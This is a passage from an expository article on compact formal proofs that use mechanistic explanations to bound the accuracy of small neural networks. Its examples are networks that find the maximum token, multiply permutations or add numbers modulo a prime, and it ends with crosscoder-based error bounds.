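Suppose a sequence contains two different tokens, x and y, that are both smaller than the maximum. Replacing y with a second x raises s exactly when

w_x(v_x − s) > w_y(v_y − s).

Replacing x with a second y raises s exactly when the inequality is reversed. So one of the two replacements always gives the rival a lead at least as large as in the original sequence. If the network gets both altered sequences right, it must also get the original right.

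In an invented example that leaves out the last token, the maximum has a weight of 1 and a v of −20, x has a weight of 0.3 and a v of 10, and y has a weight of 0.1 and a v of 20. With one x and one y, the rival's lead is −15/1.4, or about −10.7. Replacing y with a second x makes it −8.75, and replacing x with a second y makes it about −13.3, so the original lead lies between these two values.

Repeating this replacement turns any sequence into what Gross and colleagues call pure sequences, which have at most three different tokens: the maximum, the last token, and one other. The last token can't be replaced because it affects the attention scores and the direct path. Under the cruder assumption that all the attention goes to whichever token most hurts the output, the bound is zero, because a network with no attention on the largest token could not output it.

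One check on a pure sequence can help certify many ordinary ones. Suppose the maximum is 62, the last token is 40, and exactly two of the first three tokens are smaller than 62. The repeated smaller token in the pure sequence then has 62 possible values. If 60 of them pass, C can certify all 3 × 60² = 10,800 sequences whose two smaller tokens come from those 60. It counts the other 732 sequences of this kind as wrong because they contain at least one of the two tokens that failed, although the network may well get them right.

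Position has little effect on the logits, so C can assume the worst case for it with little loss of accuracy. This further reduces the computation, because C checks only two arrangements of the tokens instead of every possible order.

Gross puts the number of sequences to check at 1,048,576, a sixteenth of the brute-force number. The number of operations falls by a factor of about four million. The rest of the reduction comes from computing the five tables once and looking values up in them, whereas brute force runs the whole network for each sequence.

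In the AXRP interview, Gross says the cubic proof requires only one insight from the explanation, which is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token. The proof still establishes a much higher accuracy than brute force could with the same computation. In 2^25 operations, brute force could run the network on only four sequences, which would prove an accuracy of 0.00002 per cent.

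Gross and colleagues also trained 604 networks on longer inputs, some with a larger vocabulary. The advantage of the cubic proof grows quickly with length:

| Tokens in the input | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic bound | Best sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 0.953 | 0.702 |
| 5 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 0.941 | 0.705 |
| 10 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 0.914 | 0.674 |
| 20 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 0.884 | 0.561 |

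Brute force on 20 tokens would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof finishes in under two minutes, but doubling the vocabulary from 64 to 128 tokens multiplied its number of operations by about eight for ten-token inputs.

### Merging the tokens that hardly matter

To make the proof shorter still, C has to stop checking every combination of maximum, last token and third token. The sub-cubic proofs work with pairs of tokens, so they have to treat many third tokens as one case. The explanation justifies this, because attention drops so quickly as tokens get smaller that any third token much smaller than the maximum can have little effect on the output.

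Gross and colleagues calculated how much a token below the maximum could interfere with the right answer in the network they studied most closely. Such a token could typically favour a wrong answer by up to about 43 points if it received all the attention, while the maximum typically favours the right answer by at least 7. A token one step below the maximum gets about a third as much attention as the maximum, so its effect shrinks to about 13 points, which could still outweigh the 7. The effect falls to about 4 points at two steps below and about 1 point at three.

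C therefore uses a table that gives a minimum gap below the maximum for each combination of maximum, last token and number of smaller tokens. If all the smaller tokens are at least that far below the maximum, C treats them as one group and assumes the worst case for its members. If any is closer, C counts the sequence as wrong. In that network, most gaps are between 1 and 5, and C counts about 6.9 per cent of sequences as wrong because a smaller token is too close.

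Finding the best gaps by the obvious method takes longer than the brute-force proof, but checking them takes little compute. Gross and colleagues prove that the bound is valid for any table of gaps, so a badly chosen gap can only weaken it.

This merging resembles the move from scarlet and crimson to red in the pigeon example. C drops a distinction because it has very little effect on the outcome, and accounts for that small effect by assuming the worst case for the whole group.

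### The mean+diff trick

Working with pairs creates another problem. How far ahead the right answer is depends partly on the direct path, which involves the last token and the rival answer, and partly on the head, which involves the rival answer and the maximum. Write these two contributions as f(x, y) and g(y, z), where x is the last token, y is the rival and z is the maximum. Finding the smallest value of f + g directly means checking 64^3, or 262,144, combinations. The quick alternative is to find the smallest f and the smallest g separately, each from a table of 4,096 numbers, and add them:

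min(f + g) ≥ min f + min g.

This is valid but can be far too low, because the smallest f and the smallest g may belong to different rivals. Some invented numbers show the effect, with two possible values for each variable:

| Rival y | f, x = 0 | f, x = 1 | Average of f | g, z = 0 | g, z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 13 |

The right answer is always at least 10 points ahead. But the smallest f is 0, for rival 1, and the smallest g is also 0, for rival 0. The quick method therefore gives a lead of 0, which isn't enough to certify anything.

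In this table f varies a lot with the rival and only a little with the last token. The mean+diff trick takes advantage of that. It averages f over x to get f̄(y), moves that average into the other term, and leaves only the differences behind:

min(f + g) ≥ min(f̄ + g) + min(f − f̄).

The trick adds f̄ in one place and subtracts it in the other, so the total is unchanged. The smallest value of f̄ + g is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5, and the smallest value of f − f̄ is 10 − 11 = −1. Adding these gives a bound of 9.5, close to the true value of 10, and computing it still involves only pairs. If f varied widely with the last token, the differences f − f̄ would be large and the trick could make the bound worse.

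On the real networks, the best sub-cubic proof takes about 2^21 operations, or 2 million, and gives a bound of 0.702. Without the trick, the bound is 0.349 for roughly the same number of operations. The doubling comes entirely from knowing which quantities hardly vary. The trick helps less with longer inputs, raising the bound only from 0.486 to 0.561 for 20 tokens.

| Proof | What it uses from the explanation | Operations | Bound | Unexplained dimensions |
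|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | The head averages over tokens, and position hardly matters | 2^25 | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | Also, much smaller tokens get little attention | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic with mean+diff | Also, some contributions barely vary | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |

Other sub-cubic strategies replace the attention matrix with its rank-one approximation and then bound the error. The best of these proves an accuracy of at least 0.675. It avoids multiplying out the full attention matrix, but the number of operations still grows with the square of the vocabulary size. For these networks it takes about 2^22 operations, slightly more than the proof that gives 0.702. Also approximating the separate matrices that are multiplied to form the attention matrix lowers the bound to about 0.3, because the worst-case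 errors compound.

### Counting what the proof leaves unexplained

The last column of the table gives the unexplained dimensionality, Gross and colleagues' measure of how much understanding a proof uses. It is the number of free parameters still needed to determine the network's behaviour once the explanation is assumed. To calculate it, they take each part of the network that the proof treats as a black box, count the numbers needed to specify what that part does, and add up the counts.

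Brute force treats the entire network as a black box, so it has to allow for any function that assigns 64 logits to each of 64^4 sequences. Specifying such a function takes 64^5, or 2^30, numbers. The cubic proof uses how the five tables fit together but assumes nothing about their contents. The tables have 12,800 entries in total, or about 2^14. Proofs that also use the rank-one form of the attention matrix reduce the count to about 2^12.

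Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, which seems right. Most of it comes from the large drops between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic group. The relationship can reverse within the sub-cubic group, where the best rank-one proof leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the best proof overall but takes more operations. Part of the correlation also follows from the definitions, because a proof has to compute or check the numbers it does not explain.

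Gross and colleagues also argue that we can learn about a network from short proofs. For example, they found that replacing each row of the direct path with the average row hardly changed the bound, so the direct path barely depends on the last token. But they acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. They had already worked out the main explanation with standard interpretability methods.

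### Better explanations at the same length

A bound might be looser only because the proof is shorter, so Gross and colleagues also compared networks under the same strategy. Each strategy takes roughly the same number of operations on every network, but the networks differ in how close their attention matrices are to rank one. They measured this closeness by the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest, which averages 620 with a standard deviation of 130. The higher the ratio, the more faithfully "attention depends on token size" describes that network.

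The networks with higher ratios got tighter bounds. The trend was clearest for one strategy, where the best-fitting line was

tightness = 0.44 + 0.00020 × ratio,

with an R² of 0.41, meaning that the ratio accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in tightness between networks. The effect is fairly small. Going from one standard deviation below the average ratio to one above raises the predicted tightness from about 0.54 to 0.59. In the networks with longer inputs or a larger vocabulary, R² for the same strategy ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

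This trend is to be expected because the strategy bounds the error of the rank-one approximation by σ, the largest singular value of the matrix the approximation leaves out. Two entries in the same row of that leftover matrix can differ by at most √2 × σ. With σ = 13, the limit is about 18, or 3.3 after the network's scaling. One step in token size contributes only 1.24, so C has to allow for the leftover matrix cancelling out a lead of two or three steps. This allowance is smaller for networks with a smaller σ.

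The result is therefore more a check that the method works as it should than a surprising fact about networks. It is still useful because it shows that tightness can measure an explanation's faithfulness even when length is held fixed.

### Parts that resisted compression

None of the 102 strategies handles copying efficiently. Every sub-cubic proof still multiplies out the full 64 × 64 copying matrix, which takes an amount of computation that grows with the square of the vocabulary size. "The head copies the token it attends to" is a very short description, but it doesn't reduce the computation C needs to check that the copying works.

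A perfect copying matrix would have the same number all along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which requires a rank of 64. The network's copying matrix has a rank of at most 32, because every token passes through 32 dimensions, yet each token's own logit is still usually the largest. Gross and colleagues could not explain how the separate matrices achieve this in a way that would let C avoid multiplying them. More generally, the parts of the proof they could not shorten seemed to them to be the parts of the network they did not understand.

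The networks are also far simpler than real language models. They have one layer and no MLP layers, the blocks of units with a nonlinear function such as ReLU that usually follow attention. C can combine several matrices into one table only because nothing nonlinear comes between them. In the AXRP interview, Gross says that MLP layers were the hardest parts to compress in later work on networks that include them.

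There are also technical gaps. Gross and colleagues wrote Q on paper and didn't have a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs) verify it. Q also concerns exact real numbers, while computers round their results. They expect existing methods to be able to bound the effect of rounding, but left that to future work.

They regard it as an open question whether the approach can work for larger models, and argue that this depends mostly on whether interpretability can produce faithful explanations of those models. So far, guarantees for language models rest on much stronger assumptions. *BlockCert* (2025) bounds the error of simplified versions of a transformer's blocks and combines the results into a bound for the whole model. The combined bound assumes a limit on how much each block can amplify a change in its input, because *BlockCert* cannot prove a useful limit for all the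 blocks of a real transformer. The bound also uses errors measured on sample data, so it is not guaranteed to hold for every possible input.

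## Comparing rival explanations by the proofs they support

Gross and colleagues' proofs differ in how much of a single explanation they use. Proofs can also help when researchers disagree about how a network works. For example, they have disagreed about how small networks multiply permutations, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to resolve this in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* by turning the rival explanations into verifiers.

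### Multiplying permutations

A permutation of five objects rearranges them among five places. There are 120 permutations, and doing one after another always gives one of the 120. The product xy is the result of doing y first and then x. The order matters. Swapping the objects in places 1 and 2, and then those in places 2 and 3, moves the object in place 1 to place 3. Doing the swaps in the reverse order moves it to place 2. Leaving everything where it is is a permutation too, called the identity, and every permutation x has an inverse, x⁻¹, that undoes it. A set with a product of this kind is a group, and this one is called S₅.

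The networks receive two permutations, x and y, and produce a logit for each of the 120 possible answers, z. There are 14,400 pairs of inputs, and Wu and colleagues trained on 40 per cent of them. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the same task, points out that the remaining pairs contain no new permutations, only new combinations, so a network can get them right only by learning the rule. Each network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons:

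f(z | x, y) = bias(z) + Σ uᵢ(z) ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)].

Each neuron has a left number for x and a right number for y. The network adds the two, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by an output weight for each possible answer. The rival explanations are about what these numbers are and why they give the right answer.

### Matrices, cosets and sets of vectors

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained the networks through representations. A representation assigns each permutation x a matrix ρ(x) so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). It is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller representations, and S₅ has seven irreducible representations. On this account, the network turns x and y into matrices and multiplies them. It then scores each answer z by the trace of ρ(xyz⁻¹), which is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when z = xy. In the network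 they studied most closely, two irreducible representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Discarding the rest of the logits cut the test loss by 70 per cent.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. They noticed instead that each neuron's numbers take only a few values. In one example, the left number depends only on which object x moves to place 1, and the right number only on where y moves the object in place 5.

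| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left number, if x moves the object in this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right number, if y moves the object in place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two numbers cancel exactly when the places match, which is when xy moves the object in place 5 to place 1. If the neuron fires, xy does not make this move. The 24 permutations that move an object from one given place to another form a coset, and the neuron outputs zero for all 24 in its coset. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs more neurons with the signs reversed. The 25 combinations of starting place and final place are together enough to identify any permutation.

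Wu and colleagues think both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but leave out how the neurons combine. The first does not explain how ReLU could multiply matrices. The second specifies which permutations share a number but not what the numbers should be, and many choices of numbers that cancel in the right places would still make a poor network.

Their own explanation starts from sets of vectors that the matrices of a representation merely permute. One four-dimensional representation of S₅ permutes five evenly spaced vectors. For permutations of four objects, the corresponding vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron. If B is such a set, the network has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors b and b′ in B (or several neurons that jointly do the work of one). Up to scaling, its numbers are

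l(x) = b·ρ(x)a, r(y) = −a·ρ(y)b′, u(z) = −b·ρ(z)b′,

where a is a single vector that all the pairs share.

This accounts for both earlier observations, because a neuron's left or right numbers have this form exactly when they are constant on cosets and come from a single irreducible representation. It also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another. The smallest set of vectors has 5 members for the more frequently learned representation and 10 for the other, so complete circuits for them need 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

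Later theory supports the part about individual neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses similar networks that square their activations instead of applying ReLU and train on the whole multiplication table. It proves that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation. The neuron's coefficients form rank-one matrices that align across the layers, as Wu and colleagues had observed. For groups such as S₅, where the order of multiplication matters, the theorem does not cover how neurons combine.

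### One run for 14,400 questions

Wu and colleagues follow Gross and colleagues' general method, so their bounds are valid even if the explanation is false. The verifier receives the explanation as a list of labels that assigns each neuron a representation and its vectors. It builds an idealised network that fits the labels exactly, then finds that network's margin M, the smallest lead the right answer has over any other.

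The real network differs from the idealised one, so the verifier also bounds how much harm the difference could do. If f̃ stands for the idealised logits, the harm on inputs x and y is at most

[f̃(xy) − f(xy)] + max |f̃(z) − f(z)|,

where the maximum is over the wrong answers z. The first term is how far the right answer's logit falls, and the second is the most that a wrong answer's logit could rise. If an upper limit on this sum is smaller than M, the real network must be right about x and y. The share of the 14,400 pairs that pass is the bound on accuracy.

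Finding M by running the idealised network on every pair would save nothing, but the set B has a symmetry that makes this unnecessary. Any ρ(x) only reorders the vectors in B, so the sum over all pairs of vectors stays the same if ρ(x)b replaces b and ρ(y⁻¹)b′ replaces b′. After that substitution, the logit is

f̃(z | x, y) = −Σ b·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ ReLU[a·b − a·b′].

The inputs now appear only in x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity when z = xy. Every pair of inputs therefore produces the same 120 logits in a different order, and the correct answer always gets the same logit. Running the idealised network once, on any pair, gives the margin for every pair.

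For the representation with five vectors, it is easy to see why the right answer wins. Let v₁ to v₅ be the values of a·b for the five vectors, and let p be the permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹. The logit is then a constant minus a penalty,

Σ max(0, vᵢ − v_p(i)).

The identity moves nothing, so the right answer has no penalty. If the five values were 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, an answer that differed by one swap of neighbouring places would lose 1 point. No wrong answer would lose less, so the margin would be 1.

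The symmetry holds only for the idealised network, so the verifier still has to go through each pair when it bounds the distance to the real one. It saves time by comparing the two networks' neurons and multiplying the difference by an upper bound on the size of the output weights, instead of computing all 120 logits. For m neurons and a group of size |G|, the number of operations is proportional to m|G|³ for brute force and m|G|² for this verifier. With 128 neurons and 120 permutations, those products are 221 million and 1.8 million.

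Wu and colleagues' verifier for the coset explanation builds an idealised network by averaging each neuron's numbers over the cosets. It must then assume the worst case for everything the explanation doesn't specify.

### A bound for about half the networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and ran the verifiers on all of them.

| Verifier | Networks | Mean bound on accuracy | Mean time |
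|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | All 100 | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Sets of vectors | All 100 | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Sets of vectors | The 55 that fit the explanation | 91.7% | not given separately |
| Cosets | All | 0% | not given |

The new verifier is only about three times as fast as brute force, although the two products differ by a factor of 120. At this size, steps not included in those products presumably take up much of the running time.

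Most bounds were close to either 100 per cent or zero, and hardly any were near the mean of 50.4 per cent. The 55 networks that fit the explanation had an average bound of 91.7 per cent. They account for practically the whole mean, since 0.55 × 91.7 is 50.4, so the other 45 must average about zero. The bound reached at least 95 per cent on 45 of the 100 networks. That leaves about ten of the 55 for which Wu and colleagues found nothing wrong with the explanation but could not prove an accuracy that high.

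The zeros led Wu and colleagues to look for differences between the networks, and they found two. In some networks, the vector a varies from one pair to another. These networks have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training reached a poor solution. In others, some pairs of vectors are missing. The researchers suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with something like a numerical integral. Either difference invalidates the substitution that makes the idealised network symmetric.

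All 100 networks had passed the earlier tests, which checked that their neurons concentrated on cosets and came from single irreducible representations. Those tests did not reveal that nearly half the networks worked differently. This is probably the study's most useful result, because the failed proofs showed researchers which networks the explanation did not fit and where it was wrong.

The 91.7 per cent average is partly a consequence of how Wu and colleagues sorted the networks. They sorted them by inspection after seeing which bounds had failed, and used the two faults that break the proof as their criteria. Replacing a network's weights with the idealised ones gives better independent evidence. This lowered the loss in every network that fit the explanation, so the parts that the explanation omits were not helping to reduce it.

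The explanation failed more often for the other groups tested. It failed for 48 per cent of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78 per cent of those trained on A₅, the 60 permutations of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps. Missing pairs were the more common fault for A₅. The method also gave no meaningful bound on the networks' cross-entropy loss, even for S₅, because loss depends on how confident a network is in its answers and the proofs were designed only to show which answer scores highest.

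### Tight bounds and vacuous ones

A tight bound proved in less time than brute force would take is strong evidence for an explanation. The bound shows that the real network stays close enough to the idealised one to give the same answer on nearly every input, including inputs that nobody ran. A wrong explanation would usually produce an idealised network that has a small margin or is far from the real weights. The bound does not rule out other good explanations, since one that led to a similar idealised network would support the same proof.

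A bound of zero is much weaker evidence against an explanation. Someone has to translate an informal account into a verifier, and a poor translation can fail to use what the account gets right. Wu and colleagues say that their coset verifier may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions. Its idealised networks had a positive margin, but the limit on their distance from the real networks was larger than that margin. Wu and colleagues' own explanation implies that neurons concentrate on cosets, so by their argument the coset account is partly true. This verifier could not get a guarantee from cosets, but a better one might.

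Stander and colleagues had supported their account by intervening on the networks and checking that the results matched their predictions. They predicted, for example, that the left and right numbers would cancel if both changed sign but not if only one did. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add whole numbers modulo 53, keeping only the remainder after division by 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups, so the coset account cannot apply.

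| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention affected both kinds of network in the same direction. Stander and colleagues had found it particularly telling that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowers the loss. Wu and colleagues have a simpler explanation. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and in their circuit the t/2 parts add up to zero, so using |t| instead roughly doubles the activations, which makes an already accurate network more confident.

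These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them does little to confirm it. However, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks trained on modular addition use "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that a neuron treats similarly but not identically, even when the modulus is prime. If so, the interventions might be detecting something that both kinds of network share. They would still not establish Stander and colleagues' more specific account, in which neurons take equal values on exact cosets.

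### Modular addition as numerical integration

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) also study modular addition in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. Their main network is a small transformer that adds two numbers a and b modulo 59. Its one MLP layer has 512 neurons. Earlier researchers had established what this layer does only by running it on every input.

The network places each number a on a circle at the angle ka, where k is one of a few frequencies. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares two ways networks can combine the points for a and b. A "clock" circuit adds the angles, while a "pizza" circuit adds the points as vectors. The networks in Yip and colleagues' study use pizza circuits. The average of the two points lies at the angle k(a + b)/2, or directly opposite it, so the MLP layer has to double the angle. The network can then score each answer c by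 cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

Yip and colleagues found that the layer does this by approximating an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron has a fixed angle φᵢ that shifts its input, and its output weights are shifted by almost exactly twice that angle. The neuron's contribution is the area of one rectangle. The rectangle's height is the value of the integrand at φᵢ, and its width depends on the size of the neuron's weights. Adding up the neurons adds up the rectangles.

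Such a sum can quickly become accurate as rectangles are added. For example, when a + b and c are both zero, the integral is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced rectangles of equal width, with one at φ = 0, give 0.785, and twenty-four give 0.678. The real network has over a hundred neurons on average for each of its four main frequencies, though their angles are only roughly evenly spaced.

The integral makes a short proof possible because its value is known for every a, b and c. The proof only has to bound how far the rectangles can differ from the curve, which it does for the part of the layer that comes from the |t|/2 half of ReLU. The curve's slope never exceeds 2 in absolute value, so at a distance d from φᵢ the rectangle's height is wrong by at most 2d. Adding these limits over all the rectangles, plus an allowance for output shifts that aren't exactly double, bounds the error for every input.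 This takes time proportional to the number of neurons, and the verifier never runs the layer on any of the 3,481 pairs of numbers.

The relative error is the error divided by the average size of the integral. A relative error of 1 would be no better than assuming that the layer outputs zero.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error, from brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
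| Error bound provable in linear time | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The provable error is roughly 11 to 16 times the actual error. The brute-force results show that the explanation is accurate and that most of the looseness comes from the proof. The rectangles are crowded in some stretches of the curve and sparse in others, and the resulting errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues could not find an efficient way to account for the cancellation, so their proof adds up the errors as if they all had the same sign. They describe this as a gap in their understanding of how the network integrates.

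They repeated the analysis on 151 networks trained from different random seeds. In 100 of these, the main input and output frequencies matched for every neuron, and they computed error bounds only for those. The 100 networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and the actual errors were all below 0.1 for 295 of them (82 per cent). For those 295, the median bound on the integration error was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for assuming that the output is zero, which is about 0.47 on the table's relative scale. The integral therefore seems to describe most of these networks well, but the error bounds leave out about a third of the 151.

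In theory, the pizza circuit multiplies its logits by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which makes the right answer hard to distinguish when that factor is near zero. Yet the main network's logits fit the clock formula, which has no such factor, better than the pizza formula (an R² of 0.98 against 0.86). With this analysis, Yip and colleagues also traced the difference to a weaker second frequency in most neurons. This frequency is twice the main one, and it adds to the right answer's logit just when the main frequency does not.

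This proof covers the main calculation in one layer and leaves out several smaller contributions to the logits, including the second frequencies and the skip connection around the MLP layer. Unlike Wu and colleagues' proofs, it doesn't bound the network's accuracy.

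## Why shorter proofs give looser bounds, and attempts to tighten them

A bound can be loose for two reasons. The explanation may leave out something the network does, as it did for the permutation networks with missing pairs of vectors. Or the explanation may be accurate except for small errors that cancel in the real network, while the proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the same direction, as in the modular addition proof.

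Measuring the leftover error directly distinguishes these cases, if there is enough compute to do it. A large leftover means the explanation is incomplete. If the leftover is small but the provable bound on it is large, a better description of the main mechanism probably won't tighten the bound much.

### How small errors compound

Suppose part of a network multiplies a row of numbers, a, by two matrices, B and C:

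a = (1, 1)

B has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2)

C has rows (3, 0) and (0, 2)

We want to find the gap between the two entries of aBC. Multiplying everything out gives aB = (1, 1) and aBC = (3, 2), so the gap is 1.

Gross and colleagues use a shortcut that avoids some of the multiplication. For each row of a matrix, it keeps only the spread, which is the largest entry minus the smallest. For any row of numbers v and matrix M, the gap between two entries of vM is at most

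Σ |vₖ| × spread(row k of M).

The rows of C have spreads of 3 and 2. Using the shortcut only for the last multiplication, with v = aB = (1, 1), gives a limit of 3 + 2 = 5. This is too high because the spreads don't show which entry in each row was larger. One row of C raises the first entry and the other raises the second, so they nearly cancel in the gap.

We can also avoid multiplying a by B. The first row of B then contributes 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8 and the second contributes 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 7, for a limit of 15. This calculation ignores the minus signs in B as well. Each skipped multiplication discards more of the signs that made the real errors cancel.

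The same thing happens in the network that finds the largest of four tokens, where the attention scores come from a product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the largest rank-one pieces from each matrix and asked how much the rest could change the difference between two tokens' scores. The slides for a talk by Gross, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), line up four answers for the same network:

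| How the proof limits the leftover difference | Limit |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and find the largest difference within a row | 1.8 |
| Multiply all four and double the largest entry | 2.0 |
| Multiply some of them, then use the spreads | 5.7 |
| Multiply none of them and use the spreads throughout | 97 |

The last method takes roughly one operation for each of the matrices' 6,144 entries, while multiplying the matrices together takes more than 200,000 multiplications. Other methods that need little computation do no better overall. Multiplying the largest singular values of the four matrices gives a limit of about 43, and the Frobenius norm, a measure of matrix size that takes even less computation, gives 2,732.

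The effect of these limits depends on their size relative to the differences in attention between tokens. The network divides attention scores by √32 before applying softmax, and each increase of one in token size then adds about 1.24 to the score. The true leftover of 1.8 can therefore shift a score by about a quarter of a step, and a limit of 5.7 is still less than one step. A limit of 97 is about 14 steps, so the verifier would have to allow for a token 13 below the maximum getting more attention than the maximum. Only about 40 per cent of sequences have every smaller token at least 14 below the maximum, which helps to explain why this shortcut lowers the accuracy bound to about 0.3.

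### Noise with no short explanation

A cleverer proof might show, without multiplying the matrices, that the errors cancel. But they may cancel only because the numbers are unrelated. Gross and colleagues call such errors structureless noise and speculate that there is often no short, understandable explanation of why this noise doesn't build up from layer to layer.

In the AXRP interview, Gross illustrates the problem with random vectors, which are almost always nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors is typically about 0.03. Anyone can predict this without looking at the vectors, but proving it for 10,000 particular vectors takes a lot of computation, because two of them might happen to point the same way and there are about 50 million pairs to check. Gross says a faster check would require either solving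 open problems in theoretical computer science or choosing the vectors by some system that limits their overlap.

The leftover attention matrices look much like random numbers. When Gross and colleagues replaced their entries with random values of similar size, the largest difference within a row averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. The real figure is 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so the noise has some structure. The errors are larger for larger tokens, possibly because sequences with a large maximum tend to have a wider gap below it, so noise does less harm there. The average from random entries is still far closer to the real figure than the limit of 97 is, but it is too low to serve as a bound.

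Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked why the proof shouldn't simply multiply the matrices. Gross agreed that this would not take too much computation, even in a large network. But when there are nonlinear functions between the matrices, the proof has to cover the different ways those functions could respond, and the work approaches that of running the network on every input.

Another approach is to change the network. Gross was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress noise that serves no function. But some noise in one circuit comes from another circuit that does useful work, so training cannot simply remove it. To deal with this noise, he thinks researchers would have to rearrange the network so that whatever happens to cancel on average cancels systematically. The resulting network would be easier to verify, but it would differ somewhat from the one they wanted to explain.

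### A proof from a crosscoder

So far, people have had to design each compact proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to construct one automatically. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once. It represents each token with a single list of feature activations, u, and has a separate decoder, Wₗ, for each layer l. Its estimate of that layer's activations is Wₗu.

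The proof follows the error in this estimate through the network. Let εₗ₋₁ be a limit on the error at one layer, and let fₗ be the function that computes the next layer's activations. The error at the next layer is then at most

εₗ = Kₗεₗ₋₁ + ‖fₗ(Wₗ₋₁u) − Wₗu‖.

Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The first term is the old error multiplied by Kₗ. The second is the new error, the difference between the real layer's output on the crosscoder's estimate and the crosscoder's prediction.

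This recursion makes it difficult to prove tight bounds for deep networks. Suppose the error starts at 0.1, and each layer can double it and then adds another 0.1. The upper bound on the error is 0.3 after one layer, 3.1 after four and about 205 after ten. The real error might stay near 0.1 throughout if the layers rarely stretch errors in the directions where those errors occur.

Computing the new error separately for every input would save nothing over brute force. The study therefore approximates the layer by adding up functions gᵥ that each depend on one feature, and splits the new error in two:

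‖fₗ(Wₗ₋₁u) − Σ gᵥ(uᵥ)‖ + ‖Σ gᵥ(uᵥ) − Wₗu‖.

The first part is the interaction between features, or how far their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the MLP layers, the study calculates each neuron's output from only its dominant feature, the one that contributes most to its input, and treats the others as error. For example, if two features contribute 3 and −2, the neuron's real output is ReLU(1) = 1, but the dominant feature alone would give 3. The error is 2, the size of the omitted contribution. ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the error can't exceed the total size of the omitted contributions, but it can be smaller. With contributions of −3 and 2, the output is zero with or without the second feature, but the proof still allows for an error of 2.

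The study then trains the crosscoder with an added penalty on these omitted contributions, using a small language model that writes simple stories. Without the penalty, the dominant feature accounts for an average of 30 per cent of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. The penalty can raise this share to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. At a penalty strength of 1,000, the share reaches 80 per cent and the loss is about 20 per cent higher.

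The researchers tested how much of the second layer's performance depends on the dominant feature at each neuron by deleting all the others. At a penalty strength of 200, the dominant features alone kept 63 per cent of the performance that the full set of features recovered. Without the penalty, they kept 10 per cent. The 80 per cent share was measured at a penalty stronger than 200. At a strength of 1,000, the full set of features recovered only half as much of the second layer's performance as it did without the penalty.

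The penalty therefore seems to exchange one source of looseness for the other. It makes the features interact less, so the crosscoder's account is easier to verify, but past a certain point the account also leaves out more of what the network does. Something similar might happen with any explanation trained to be easy to prove.

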